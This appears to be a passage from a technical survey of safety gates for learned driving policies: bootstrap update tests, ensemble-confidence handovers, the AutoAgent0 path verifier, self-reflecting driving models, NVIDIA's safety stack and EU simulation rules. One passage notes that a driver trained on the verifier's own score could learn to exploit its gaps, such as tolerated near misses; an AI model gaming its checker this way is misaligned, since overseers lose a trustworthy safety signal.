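With $\delta$ at 5%, the first three checks get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however long the checking goes on. However, the Hoeffding calculation then needs more data, about 6.1 million episodes instead of 1.5 million at the hundredth check. More efficient methods can also keep a bound valid at all times, but they still need more data than a single planned test. They also rely on the new drives coming from the same kind of traffic as the old ones.

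### A test before every update

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, built this kind of gate into the training of a simulated driving policy. In each round, the current policy completes 39 drives. Of these, 13 go into the training data and 26 into the test data. Training on the first group produces a candidate policy, and importance sampling on the second group estimates its score. The candidate replaces the current policy only if

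$$\rho_-(\pi_{\text{candidate}}) > \rho(\pi_{\text{current}}),$$

where $\rho_-$ is a bootstrap lower bound at 90% confidence and $\rho$ is the current policy's average score on the same test drives. After a rejection, the software adds another 39 drives and tries again.

Long drives weaken the bounds less here because the candidate is never very different from the current policy. Its training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), removes most of the incentive to change any action's probability by more than 20% at once. This discourages probability ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 but does not strictly prevent them.

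In one test, a truck cut in from 15 metres ahead, and in another, a car 10 metres ahead braked at 8 metres per second squared. Each planner ran each test 100 times, and the results were good.

| Planner | Truck cuts in, no collision | Car ahead brakes, no collision |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the statistical gate | 100% | 100% |
| PPO without it | 80% | 100% |
| Rule-based planner | 27% | 0% |

In ordinary motorway traffic, the gated version's success rate was 21 percentage points higher than plain PPO's and 10 points higher than the rule-based planner's. Its score also rose steadily during training, while plain PPO's went up and down. Lowering the confidence level to 80% or 70% made updates more frequent and progress less stable.

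The rule-based planner, which also served as the fallback, used the intelligent driver model and MOBIL, two of the models from the 2020 merging experiment. Its failure in the braking test is not surprising, because the simulated car could brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. From 25 metres per second it would need 62.5 metres to stop, while the car ahead would need only 39. The gap between them was 10 metres, so only a lane change could have helped.

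Hu and colleagues call the improvement "monotonic", meaning that no update makes the policy worse. Their test does not guarantee this. It treats the current policy's score as exact, although that score comes from as few as 26 drives. It also reuses those drives after each rejection, so candidates that are no better than the current policy get repeated chances to pass.

The bound also applies to reward, in which good driving can offset a collision. In Hart and Knoll's experiment, a collision subtracts 20 points and each step at the speed limit adds 1.5. A bound on the collision rate would suit a safety gate better, but 26 crash-free drives cannot rule out a rate of 10%.

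### Finding the drives behind a good estimate

If the estimate favours the new policy, engineers can check which drives account for the improvement. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) developed a way to do this for medical treatment policies and demonstrated it on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

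The method needs a model that gives the probability of each possible next state. The software applies the three steps of counterfactual reasoning (abduction, action and prediction) to every recorded episode, with the new policy in place of the old one. The average of the results equals the model's overall estimate for the new policy, so the estimated gain splits exactly into one contribution per episode, and experts can review the episodes with the largest contributions first.

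In driving, this kind of inspection might show that most of a new policy's estimated gain comes from 12 recorded crashes that it would supposedly have avoided because the van slowed down. If the videos show that the van's driver never looked up, that gain depends on a reaction that the evidence contradicts. In the sepsis example, the inspection exposed dangerous assumptions behind a policy that off-policy evaluation had overrated.

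Data cannot determine what would have happened in an individual episode if the car had acted differently. Suppose half of all early merges end in a crash, and so do half of all late ones. These rates don't show whether a late merge would have been safe in an episode where an early merge crashed. Half the van drivers may be inattentive and hit the car either way, in which case the late merge would certainly have crashed too. Or half may hit only early mergers and the other half only late ones, which produces the same crash rates, but then the late merge would certainly have been safe.

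Oberst and Sontag choose between such explanations with an assumption they call *counterfactual stability*. Roughly, the outcome should change only if the new policy makes some other outcome relatively more likely than it was. In the example nothing has become more likely, so the crash would still have happened. Their model meets this condition by picking the next state as

$$s' = \arg\max_i \,(\log p_i + g_i),$$

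where $p_i$ is the probability of state $i$ and the $g_i$ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution. The software infers the $g_i$ from the recorded outcome, then reuses them with the new policy's probabilities.

The stability assumption is reasonable, but no experiment on recorded data can test it. The method also handles only a limited number of distinct states, so engineers would have to sort continuous speeds and positions into categories. It is best suited to rejecting a policy whose average result makes it look better than it is. A policy whose largest gains all look plausible could still fail in ways that the model leaves out.

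### Trusting the policy only in familiar situations

The gates above accept or reject a policy for all traffic at once. A group at Tsinghua University has worked on accepting it one decision at a time, wherever the training data provide enough evidence. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu et al., 2021), a rule-based policy does the ordinary driving. The learned policy takes over only if the rule-based one seems to be performing badly and confidence in the learned one is high. Even a poorly trained policy can then be useful, because it drives only in the situations it has learned to handle.

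*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to a car that keeps learning from its own driving. The method, DCARL, uses a "worst confidence value", a pessimistic estimate of the learned policy's performance given the data so far. The default policy keeps control until the learned policy looks better by that estimate. In simulation and on an experimental vehicle, the combination matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage of training. The group also demonstrated it on a vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics, though a demonstration cannot establish a crash rate.

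In *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), from the same group, detail a closely related method for such a handover. They train ten neural networks to predict the value of each possible action. Each network starts from different random settings and learns from a different random selection of the data. Their predictions should converge where data are plentiful and continue to differ where data are scarce.

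Ten times a second, the software compares each available action with the one that the baseline planner would take. It picks the action that the largest number of networks rate above the baseline's. The learned policy's action goes ahead only if it meets three conditions:

- the average of the ten predictions is at least as high as for the baseline's action
- the share of networks that prefer it exceeds a threshold
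- training has used both actions at least a minimum number of times in similar situations.

If any condition fails, the baseline planner drives for that step.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues tested this on a left turn across traffic at a T-junction in the CARLA simulator, with 1,000 attempts per test. An attempt succeeded if the car neither collided nor stood still for five seconds. As training continued, the combined system's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8%. The learned policy alone did worse than the baseline until about 120,000 training steps, but the combined system beat the baseline throughout.

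In one example, the learned policy was making a turn when the scene changed to one absent from its training data. The networks' predictions spread out, so the baseline took over and braked almost to a standstill instead of accelerating past 5 metres per second into the path of another car. The learned policy was driving again within half a second.

The spread between networks was sometimes a less clear warning. The variance of the predictions was 0.005 for a situation that had appeared 431 times in training and 0.017 for one that had never appeared. On a scale from 0 to 1, these are standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.13, which would be hard to separate with a threshold. This is why the third condition matters, and the success rate fell when the researchers removed it.

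That condition counts how often training has used an experience, and training can reuse the same one many times, so a single lucky turn could meet the minimum if it were replayed often enough. The method also groups similar situations by dividing the range of each measurement into ten parts. If each vehicle needs four numbers, a scene with four vehicles has $10^{16}$ possible combinations, while the experiment collected about 300,000 frames. Traffic produces only a small fraction of those combinations, but new ones will keep appearing for a long time.

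### What "guaranteed improvement" assumes

Cao, Jiang and colleagues use "continuous improvement" to mean that more training always improves the car's current performance or at least maintains it. They also promise that the car will never do worse than its default policy, which is easier to justify. Replacing one of the default policy's actions with a better one, then letting the default policy drive from then on, improves the expected result. If every replacement is at least as good in this sense, making all of them cannot lower the expected result. Zhou, Cao and colleagues train their networks to predict the expected result of taking one action and then following the default policy.

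The argument fails if the predictions are wrong, and small errors add up. If each accepted action lowers the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, 200 of them can lower it by 20 points. If ten networks all predict that the same action is better, that is some evidence that it is, but it does not prove a bound, for the same reason that a bootstrap is only semi-safe.

It is harder to guarantee that further training will not make the car drive worse. If a good manoeuvre happens to go badly in the next few drives, a pessimistic estimate of its value falls. The default policy then takes over again in those situations, and the car drives less well than it did the week before. More data improve the estimates in the long run, but any single batch can make them worse. A change in traffic could have a lasting effect, because the older data would describe conditions that no longer hold.

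Whether a policy counts as an improvement also depends on the reward. In the left-turn experiment, a success earned 1 point, while a collision and getting stuck both earned 0. If a baseline got stuck in 30% of attempts and collided in 3%, a policy that never got stuck but collided in 10% would count as a large improvement, and a perfect gate would approve it. The published success rate combines the two kinds of failure, so readers can't tell from it how much of the final 5.2% failure rate came from collisions.

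The experiment with different thresholds fits this concern. Requiring more than 40% of the networks to prefer an action lowered the success rate, because the hesitant baseline then drove more often. A 40% threshold is lenient because it lets the learned policy act when half the networks disagree. It may be best for getting through the junction, but a higher collision penalty could favour a stricter threshold.

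### Comparing distributions of outcomes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, use a similar handover between two learned policies. The first learns from a person who takes the wheel when it makes a mistake. The second starts as a copy of the first and then improves by reinforcement learning. For each policy's proposed action, a network predicts a whole distribution of future reward, with a mean $Q$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The confidence that the self-taught policy ($r$) is better than the human-guided one ($g$) is

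$$P(Q_r > Q_g) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Q_r - Q_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The self-taught policy drives if this confidence exceeds 85%. For example, if the two means are 110 and 100 and both standard deviations are 20, the confidence is 64% and the human-guided policy keeps control. The self-taught policy would need a mean of about 129 to take over.

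In the MetaDrive simulator, the final system reached its destination in 91% of test episodes, compared with 83% for the human-guided policy alone. Crashes fell from 0.31 to 0.16 per episode. Training caused an average of 176 safety violations, while a standard method without human guidance caused about 7,400.

Li and colleagues also tested what the confidence check contributes. Without any handover between the policies, performance temporarily dropped by 70% when reinforcement learning began. Choosing the policy with the higher predicted mean reduced the drop to 50%, and requiring 85% confidence reduced it to 20%. A 20% drop is still hard to reconcile with the stated guarantee that the combined policies perform no worse than a calculated limit.

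The formula for that limit has a problem. At the 85% setting, it guarantees that the combination will be better than the human-guided policy by an amount that grows with the maximum possible variance, so more unpredictable outcomes would mean a larger guaranteed improvement. The proof also assumes that the network's predicted means are correct, which a confidence check should test.

A deeper problem is that the standard deviation of the rewards mainly measures chance, such as whether a van driver yields, and more training data will not remove that spread. Even if the self-taught policy were known to be better on average at a busy junction, it might never reach 85%. In a situation missing from the training data, the network could predict a narrow distribution that is completely wrong, and the policy would take over when it should not. The ten networks of Zhou, Cao and colleagues are a more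 direct attempt to measure missing knowledge.

Li and colleagues then trained a small vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University for 100,000 control steps, with a person ready to intervene. The vehicle completed the training route, then handled obstacles and a busy intersection on a second route.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, add a threshold that depends on how familiar the situation is. Several networks predict the next state and the probability of a safety violation. The risk score is

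$$F = \beta \hat c + (1-\beta)\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted probability of a violation, $\hat\sigma$ is the uncertainty and $\beta$ sets their relative importance. When the score exceeds the threshold, an expert or a fallback policy takes over, and the learned policy later trains on what the expert did. The threshold drops when the networks' last prediction was badly wrong. With equal weights, a violation probability of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.6 give a score of 0.4. The learned policy might keep control on a familiar road, where the threshold is 0.5, and lose it on an unfamiliar one, where the threshold is 0.3.

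Hu, Huang and colleagues report fewer safety violations in tests that included recorded Waymo scenarios and simulated pedestrians hidden from view. But their uncertainty figure averages the spreads that the individual networks predict and leaves out the disagreement between the networks. If each network predicts a narrow range around a different answer, the average spread is small and adds little to the risk score. The threshold could still drop after a bad prediction, but the car would already have acted on that prediction.

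## Checks around large driving models

The confidence-based gates choose among a few possible actions, but many recent driving policies are much larger neural networks that turn camera images directly into a path for the next few seconds. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) adds separate software to a finished driving model to check each path before the car follows it. *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to review and revise its own plans.

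Neither design relies on reinforcement learning. The driving models in AutoAgent0 learned largely from demonstrations of ordinary driving, and Peng and colleagues' model learned from recordings of human drivers. A gate can check a policy regardless of how it was trained, but training affects which failures remain. A policy trained mostly to copy normal driving has had few examples of how to recover from dangerous situations.

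### How AutoAgent0 scores a path

A separate detector combines camera images with lidar (laser ranging) and radar to locate other road users. A rule-based verifier then gives each proposed path a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = N \cdot D \cdot P \cdot \frac{5T + 5E + 2L}{12}.$$

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| $N$, no collision | 0 if the car would hit a vehicle or object within 1.5 seconds or a pedestrian within 3, otherwise 1 |
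| $D$, drivable area | 1 if the path ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder, 0 elsewhere |
| $P$, pedestrian margin | 0 if the path fails the time-to-collision test because of a pedestrian, otherwise 1 |
| $T$, time to collision | 0 if a collision is at most a second away at some point on the path, otherwise 1 |
| $E$, progress | distance covered, as a share of the distance at 5 metres per second, up to 1 |
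| $L$, lane keeping | 1 if the path ends within 1.5 metres of a lane's centre, otherwise 0 |

$N$, $D$ and $P$ are hard conditions, because a zero in any of them makes the score zero. At higher speeds, the collision test covers a longer period, equal to the car's stopping time plus half a second. The default threshold is 0.43.

The formula has some odd consequences. A path that comes dangerously close to another vehicle has $T = 0$, but if it makes full progress and ends in its lane, it scores 7/12, or 0.58, and the verifier accepts it. The same near miss at 3 metres per second has $E = 0.6$ and scores 0.42, so the verifier rejects it even though it is slower. The verifier also rejects any path that pulls over onto the shoulder from a lane of normal width, because the path ends more than 1.5 metres from the lane's centre and scores at most $0.5 \times 10/12$, or 0.42.

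A car that waits behind a parked lorry also scores 0.58, however long it waits. AutoAgent0 therefore adds a rule that detects a persistent blockage.

AutoAgent0's verifier predicts traffic by assuming that every vehicle keeps its current steering and acceleration. It can compare dozens of paths for the car, but only against this one prediction. If the van behind the gap is holding its speed, the verifier does not test what would happen if the van accelerated. Hart and Knoll tested a single policy under several traffic scenarios.

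### From rejection to recovery

In one recorded drive, another vehicle blocked the way and none of the driving model's paths passed the checks. The software sent front-camera images and the reason for the rejection to Claude Opus 5, a vision-language model, which chose to go around the vehicle on the right. Opus 5 can choose from 15 types of manoeuvre, and the software then varies the speed and sideways distance to look for a version that passes the checks.

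The first attempts did not get the car past the blockage. Opus 5 then chose to reverse, which made room, and chose the pass on the right again. This time the car got past and finished the route without a collision.

A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, misjudged the blocking vehicle's motion and the drivable area in the same situation. It switched from creeping forward to swerving left and back to creeping. The car collided and ran out of time after 73% of the route, even though the same verifier had checked the manoeuvres. A manoeuvre can last six seconds, and once it has started, the software monitors it with lighter checks than those it passed beforehand.

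If three choices in a row produce no acceptable path, the car brakes. This last-resort braking does not have to pass the verifier because the car needs some command even when every option fails. If an obstacle is so close that the car will hit it however hard it brakes, every path scores zero, including the braking path, but braking still reduces the impact speed. However, the unverified braking has not been shown to be safe, for instance when a lorry is close behind. A gate that requires a verified backup plan checks its braking manoeuvre before the car needs it.

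### Collisions that become stops

*AutoAgent0* reports tests on two simulated benchmarks. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. Each pair has an ordinary version of a route and one with an unusual hazard, such as a wall painted to look like a road. NavSafe-∞ has 280 safety-critical scenarios in a photorealistic simulator. The table shows the share of drives that ended successfully, averaged over three repetitions. On Fail2Drive, a collision, a traffic violation or a timeout counts as a failure.

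| Benchmark | Driving model | Alone | With AutoAgent0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive | UniAD | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| Fail2Drive | SparseDriveV2 | 63.4% | 83.4% |
| Fail2Drive | BridgeDrive | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| NavSafe-∞ | LTF | 27.7% | 60.5% |
| NavSafe-∞ | DiffusionDrive | 21.0% | 52.3% |
| NavSafe-∞ | SparseDriveV2 | 48.8% | 63.6% |

These are large gains, though more than a third of the NavSafe-∞ drives still failed with the best combination. The ride also became rougher. With SparseDriveV2, the share of driving segments within the comfort limits fell from 93% to 76%.

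A second experiment added the parts of AutoAgent0 to SparseDriveV2 one at a time on Fail2Drive. Until the last part was added, the car simply braked after a rejection.

| Configuration | Collisions per 100 routes | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 44.5 | 63.4% |
| With the verifier | 9.5 | 60.0% |
| With improved detection | 5.0 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 14.5 | 83.4% |
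| All parts, with exact positions from the simulator | 11.0 | 90.3% |

The verifier prevented most collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because a car that stops and never restarts also counts as a failure. Better detection improved both collision and success rates by finding road users the system had missed and removing false detections. Adding recovery manoeuvres then raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points but added 9.5 collisions per 100 routes, about one extra collision for each extra successful route. The operator of a delivery robot might accept that trade, but the version that only brakes looks better for a car carrying passengers.

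Even with the recovery planner, the car sometimes avoids a collision but stays stopped, mostly when it has to move sideways around an obstacle in a tight space. If none of the 15 manoeuvres fits, the car brakes and eventually times out. The success rate in these scenarios rose by 18 percentage points but stayed lower than in any other group.

Exact positions would remove about two fifths of the remaining failures, so perception is the largest single problem the experiment identified. The collisions that persist with exact positions likely result from wrong predictions of traffic, near misses that the score permits, and the unchecked braking.

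### Six other monitors

The AutoAgent0 paper also compared the system with six other ways of supervising SparseDriveV2, using 160 routes and one drive per route. It reserved the other 40 routes for calibrating the uncertainty monitor. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for collisions and other violations.

| Supervision | Successful routes | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
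| None | 102 | 66.7 |
| Braking when a safe-distance rule is broken | 89 | 69.5 |
| Optimised speed on the original path | 78 | 67.7 |
| Optimised speed and steering | 90 | 62.7 |
| Slowing when the driving model is uncertain | 74 | 67.6 |
| Language model chooses whether and where to stop | 78 | 51.0 |
| Language model chooses from AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 98 | 62.6 |
| AutoAgent0 | 134 | 80.7 |

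All six alternatives completed fewer routes successfully than the unsupervised model. In one example, speed optimisation made the car brake for an obstacle and then stall until time ran out, while AutoAgent0 drove around it. Three of the alternatives still had a slightly higher driving score than the unsupervised model, so they probably prevented some violations that the success rate does not reflect. The comparison does not list collisions separately.

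The test rules also put the alternatives at a disadvantage. A correction could replace the original path only if it passed the verifier and had a higher score. Because the score rewards progress, braking can lose to a path that keeps moving. In one drive, animals crossed the road and the safe-distance monitor would have braked under its usual rules, but the driving model's path scored higher and the car collided. The results show that AutoAgent0 works better as a complete system on these routes, but they are weak evidence against the individual monitors.

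The uncertainty monitor failed in another drive because it intervened only after three high readings in a row. A pedestrian was standing in the lane, but the driving model's uncertainty rose only briefly, so the monitor never intervened and the car hit the pedestrian. In the same situation, AutoAgent0 rejected the path because of the pedestrian's position and braked.

### A simulator that waits

A request for a recovery manoeuvre took a median of 4.7 seconds with Opus 5, 4.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra and 8.9 seconds with Qwen3.5-9B. The simulator paused during each request, but on a real road, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 47 metres while it waited for Opus 5.

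These pauses occurred about once every ten seconds, with 60 completed recovery requests in about ten minutes of simulated driving across twelve profiled routes. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that, because of the pauses, its safety gains do not show that the system would protect a car during a real delay. A real car would need a fast, independent controller to keep it safe while it waited for an answer, and the situation might have changed by the time the answer came.

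The verifier is much faster, with a median of 79 milliseconds per batch of paths. But even without the language model, this set-up could not have run in real time, because the simulated car updated its controls every 50 milliseconds and SparseDriveV2 needed about 400 milliseconds to propose its paths on the shared research computers.

### A model that revises its own plan

Peng and colleagues use a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text and a driving path. It learned to imitate the drivers in 80,000 hours of recordings from 25 countries.

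The model writes a short action summary for the next 6.4 seconds before it produces a path. The summary lists speed changes, turns and lane changes, each with a start and end time. In one scene, a pedestrian was finishing a crossing and cars were queuing ahead. The first summary had the car accelerate for 1.8 seconds and then hold its speed. The model then wrote a few sentences about the pedestrian and a yield sign, followed by a new summary with a brief deceleration. It generated its path from the new summary.

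This revision depends on the summaries because the model encodes a path as six numerical codes with no obvious meaning in words. Given the correct summary, the model produced fairly accurate paths. Replacing its own summaries with ones derived from the human driver's actions cut the path error by more than 40%, so much of the error came from choosing the wrong actions.

Peng and colleagues created the training examples for reflection in three steps:

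1. The model drove through recorded scenes on paper, producing six paths from its own summary and six from the human driver's.
2. The software kept scenes in which the model's own paths were well off and the human's summary led to better ones.
3. A larger model saw the camera images and both summaries, and wrote a short explanation of why the first plan should change. Its instructions told it not to reveal that it knew what the human had done.

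The driving model then trained on about 200,000 of these examples, mixed with ordinary driving. Training rewarded it for producing the explanation, the correction and the path, but not for reproducing the faulty first summary. Peng and colleagues later repeated the process with the improved model.

The larger model had to infer the consequences of the faulty plan from images and from its knowledge of the better answer, because no simulator tested the plan. The training therefore teaches the driving model to recognise plans that differ from a human's and move them closer to the human's. Dangerous plans will often differ in this way, but so will harmless ones, such as staying in a slow lane where the human overtook.

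The model also learned when to reflect. After the first summary, it writes a word that introduces either the path or a reflection. No risk estimate or numerical threshold triggers the choice. Depending on the version, the model reflected in 8% to 22% of test scenes. It did so more often in lane changes, turns and encounters with pedestrians.

### What the reported gains measure

The main results are a 17.6% improvement in path accuracy and a 20.5% improvement in safety. The accuracy measure is the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of six possible paths the model generated for each scene. The safety measure is the share of generated paths that would overlap another road user's recorded path within five seconds.

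Both gains are relative to a model that produces a path without an action summary. The collision rate fell from 2.44% to 1.94%. Part of the improvement came from the summaries and extra training on difficult scenes, as the table shows for models without route information.

| Model | Error of closest path (m) | Average error of all six (m) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.928 | 1.828 | 2.44% |
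| With action summaries | 0.841 | 1.622 | 2.24% |
| With summaries and extra training on hard scenes | 0.791 | 1.504 | – |
| With reflection, first round | 0.765 | 1.561 | 1.91% |
| With reflection, second round | 0.765 | 1.503 | 1.94% |

Extra training on hard scenes, without reflection, produced about two thirds of the first-round improvement over action summaries alone. In the finished first-round model, switching reflection on reduced the error of the closest of six predicted paths from 0.790 to 0.765 metres but raised the average error from 1.489 to 1.561 metres. The average may matter more, because a car can follow only one path and the one closest to the human driver's cannot be identified in advance. Peng and colleagues do not give the collision rate for this comparison, so it is unclear how much reflection contributed to the safety gain.

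The tests were open-loop. The model received two seconds of recorded video and predicted a path, but the prediction did not affect what happened next. Other road users followed their recorded paths regardless of the predicted path, and small errors could not build up over a longer drive.

### Why self-revision is not a gate

Unlike a gate, Peng and colleagues' model cannot refuse a plan. It can only replace its first plan with another one, and no separate check decides whether the replacement is safe enough. It has no maximum acceptable risk and no fallback if both plans are bad. Engineers could add these parts by sending the revised path to a verifier like AutoAgent0's. Self-revision would then improve the paths the verifier receives, which could reduce the number of rejections.

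A driving model that reviews its own plans also tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the model overlooks 1 pedestrian in 1,000. A separate detector that misses 1 in 100, with independent errors, would leave 1 in 100,000 undetected. If the driving model instead reviews the same images and overlooks 90% of those pedestrians again, 90 in 100,000 remain undetected. Self-review can catch a plan that conflicts with something the model has recognised, but it helps much less with things the model has missed.

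A separate detector is not fully independent either, since darkness or a parked lorry can make both it and the driving model fail. AutoAgent0's detector is adapted from the one in BridgeDrive. On Fail2Drive, AutoAgent0 eliminated about 35% of the failures when BridgeDrive was also the driver, and about 55% when the driver was UniAD or SparseDriveV2. Shared errors may explain part of the difference, but BridgeDrive was already the best driver, and its remaining failures may have been harder to fix.

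Reviewing a plan can also make it worse. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, the car was waiting for a vehicle that had cut in, and the model's first summary had the car move off after 3.1 seconds. The model's reflection text then described accelerating as ignoring a red light, and the revised plan kept the car waiting for the full 6.4 seconds. The human driver moved off after about 4.5 seconds. When the researchers forced the first-round model to reflect on every scene, the error of the closest path rose to 0.932 metres, slightly higher than that of the model that used no summaries.

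Later work gives the reviewer more information. In *Intend, Reflect, Refine*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict a map of the road as it would look a few seconds later if the car followed its intended path, and then to revise the intention. They created the training maps with a simulator, so the model learns from examples of where its plans would lead. A final stage uses reinforcement learning, with one reward for safe and efficient paths and another for reflecting only where it is useful.

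Their larger model matched the best overall score in their comparison on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other road users do not react to the car, mainly by making more progress. It scored 98.0 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, below the 98.7 of a competing model that does not reason explicitly. Chen and colleagues rewarded safe paths using the same NAVSIM score they used in the test, and AutoAgent0's verifier uses an adapted version of it. A driver trained on that score could learn to exploit the gaps in such a verifier, including its tolerance of near misses with vehicles.

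### NVIDIA's two driving systems

NVIDIA, which employs most of the researchers behind Counterfactual VLA, uses separate safety software in its commercial product. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software uses an end-to-end AI system for the main driving and a "parallel classical safety stack", which is conventional software with explicit rules, for redundancy and guardrails. According to NVIDIA, the safety stack has its own safety-certified perception and planning, so it should be able to notice a pedestrian the AI system has missed.

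NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also refers to "independent safety checks" on its Alpamayo driving model. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the system's parts.

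None of these descriptions explains how the evaluator chooses between the two systems. They give no threshold and do not specify whether the classical system can take over a whole manoeuvre or only brake in an emergency. This matters because a system that can take over early could prevent a bad merge while the car is still in its own lane, whereas emergency braking acts only when a collision is close. The descriptions also omit how often the classical system intervenes and how many of those interventions are unnecessary.

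How independent the checker is also depends on the hardware. NVIDIA staff told Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026) that both systems in a CLA demonstration car ran on a single Orin chip, so a chip failure could disable the driving system and its checker together. The CLA offers Level 2 assistance, so a person has to supervise and can take over. The staff described a future Level 4 version, which would drive without supervision under set conditions, with added lidar and possibly two of the newer Thor chips. IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026) likewise lists redundant computers and several kinds of sensor in the design for a Level 4 S-Class.

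NVIDIA has said more about training its research models than about the model in the CLA. It says the models behind DRIVE AV learn human driving behaviour from large data sets. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, whose training ended with reinforcement learning. The company suggests using it both to train smaller models for cars and to evaluate them. Using one model for both could hide errors that it shares with the smaller models.

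TradingPedia's *Mercedes Deepens NVIDIA Alliance for Auto-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA extended their partnership in October 2026. The companies gave no launch date for the next systems and described Level 4 driving as a future goal. The ride-hailing company Bolt has also chosen NVIDIA's driving software and, according to NVIDIA, plans a European fleet of at least 25,000 Lucid cars capable of Level 4. Those cars would have no supervising driver, so the software would have to provide a safe fallback for every path it rejects.

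## European and United Nations rules on simulated evidence

Simulated tests of a driving policy count towards permission to drive only if a regulator accepts the simulator. In the European Union, that decision is part of *type-approval*, in which a national authority checks and approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area, on a fixed route or while parking. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, especially for situations that are difficult to stage on a track or a road, but approval also requires a minimum set of physical tests that the authority must conduct or witness. For vehicles that use motorways, these tests include joining a motorway while other vehicles approach from behind at various speeds, and joining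 one while a platoon drives alongside. A policy like Hart and Knoll's would therefore have to merge among real vehicles or realistic dummies.

An approval means that the authority considers the remaining risk acceptable. The manufacturer stays responsible for the vehicle's safety throughout its life.

### What a manufacturer must show about its simulator

The regulation calls the combined simulation tools a *toolchain*. The manufacturer sets out the case for trusting it in a "simulation handbook", which has to cover:

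- the purpose of the simulation, its assumptions and its known limits
- the origin and quality of the data behind it
- checks for programming mistakes and estimates of numerical error
- the inputs that affect the results most
- comparisons with real measurements
- the uncertainty of the results.

The manufacturer must also store every version of the toolchain that produced evidence for approval. The assessment ends by defining which uses the simulated results count for. For example, a toolchain might be acceptable for simulating braking on dry roads but not cameras in fog.

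One of the regulation's own requirements shows how much a single input can matter. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ is the car's hardest braking (6 metres per second squared), $\rho$ is the delay before it brakes (0.1 seconds) and $\tau$ is the time the brakes need to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of 27 metres. A simulated car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared just avoids the collision. If the real car manages only 5, it hits the other vehicle with about 24 km/h of closing speed left.

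To validate the toolchain, the manufacturer compares simulated and real values of measures such as position, speed, time to collision or the moment when braking starts. The two must agree to within a *correlation threshold*. The regulation gives no number for it, so the manufacturer sets the threshold and justifies it for the test in question. The manufacturer must also estimate how uncertain the inputs and the model are, work out the effect on the results, and add safety margins where necessary. For example, if the car's maximum braking could be between 5 and 7 metres per second squared, a sensible margin would be to require the simulated car to pass the test at 5.

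The validation scenarios must be good enough to show that the toolchain will also work in other scenarios. This is hardest to show where simulation is most useful, as with a violent cut-in. Engineers simulate a violent cut-in because they cannot safely stage it many times, so they also have few real measurements to compare with the simulation.

The approval authority, or a testing body acting for it, reviews the handbook and can choose to run physical tests to check the complete toolchain. Its assessors must demonstrate competence in two international vehicle safety standards. The regulation specifies no equivalent qualification in simulation, although assessors have to judge whether a manufacturer's error estimates are believable.

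### Where the rules give numbers

| Subject | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Vehicle cutting in at a closing speed of 60 km/h | No collision if the time to collision is above 1.64 seconds |
| Visible pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h | No collision at car speeds up to 60 km/h |
| Hidden pedestrian stepping out | Impact speed reduced by at least 20 km/h |
| Turning into a road ahead of traffic with right of way | A time to collision that allows for a 1.5-second reaction and braking at no more than 3 m/s² |
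| Stopping manoeuvre used as a fallback | Braking aimed at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure |
| Deaths | An indicative limit of 1 in 10 million hours, which the manufacturer may replace with another measure |
| Agreement between simulation and reality | No number |
| Coverage of possible scenarios | No number, but it must be reasonable |
| Unnecessary stops | No number, but they must not disrupt traffic |

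The numbers in these rules mostly describe individual manoeuvres. The policies in Xu and colleagues' roundabout simulation would probably have failed the rule on turning, because they would enter when the next car was only 1.4 seconds away, which is less than the reaction time alone.

The regulation also limits some false alarms. In one physical test, the car encounters a harmless object, such as a manhole cover or a small branch, and fails if it brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared. A gate that passed every collision test by braking hard for every object would therefore fail this test.

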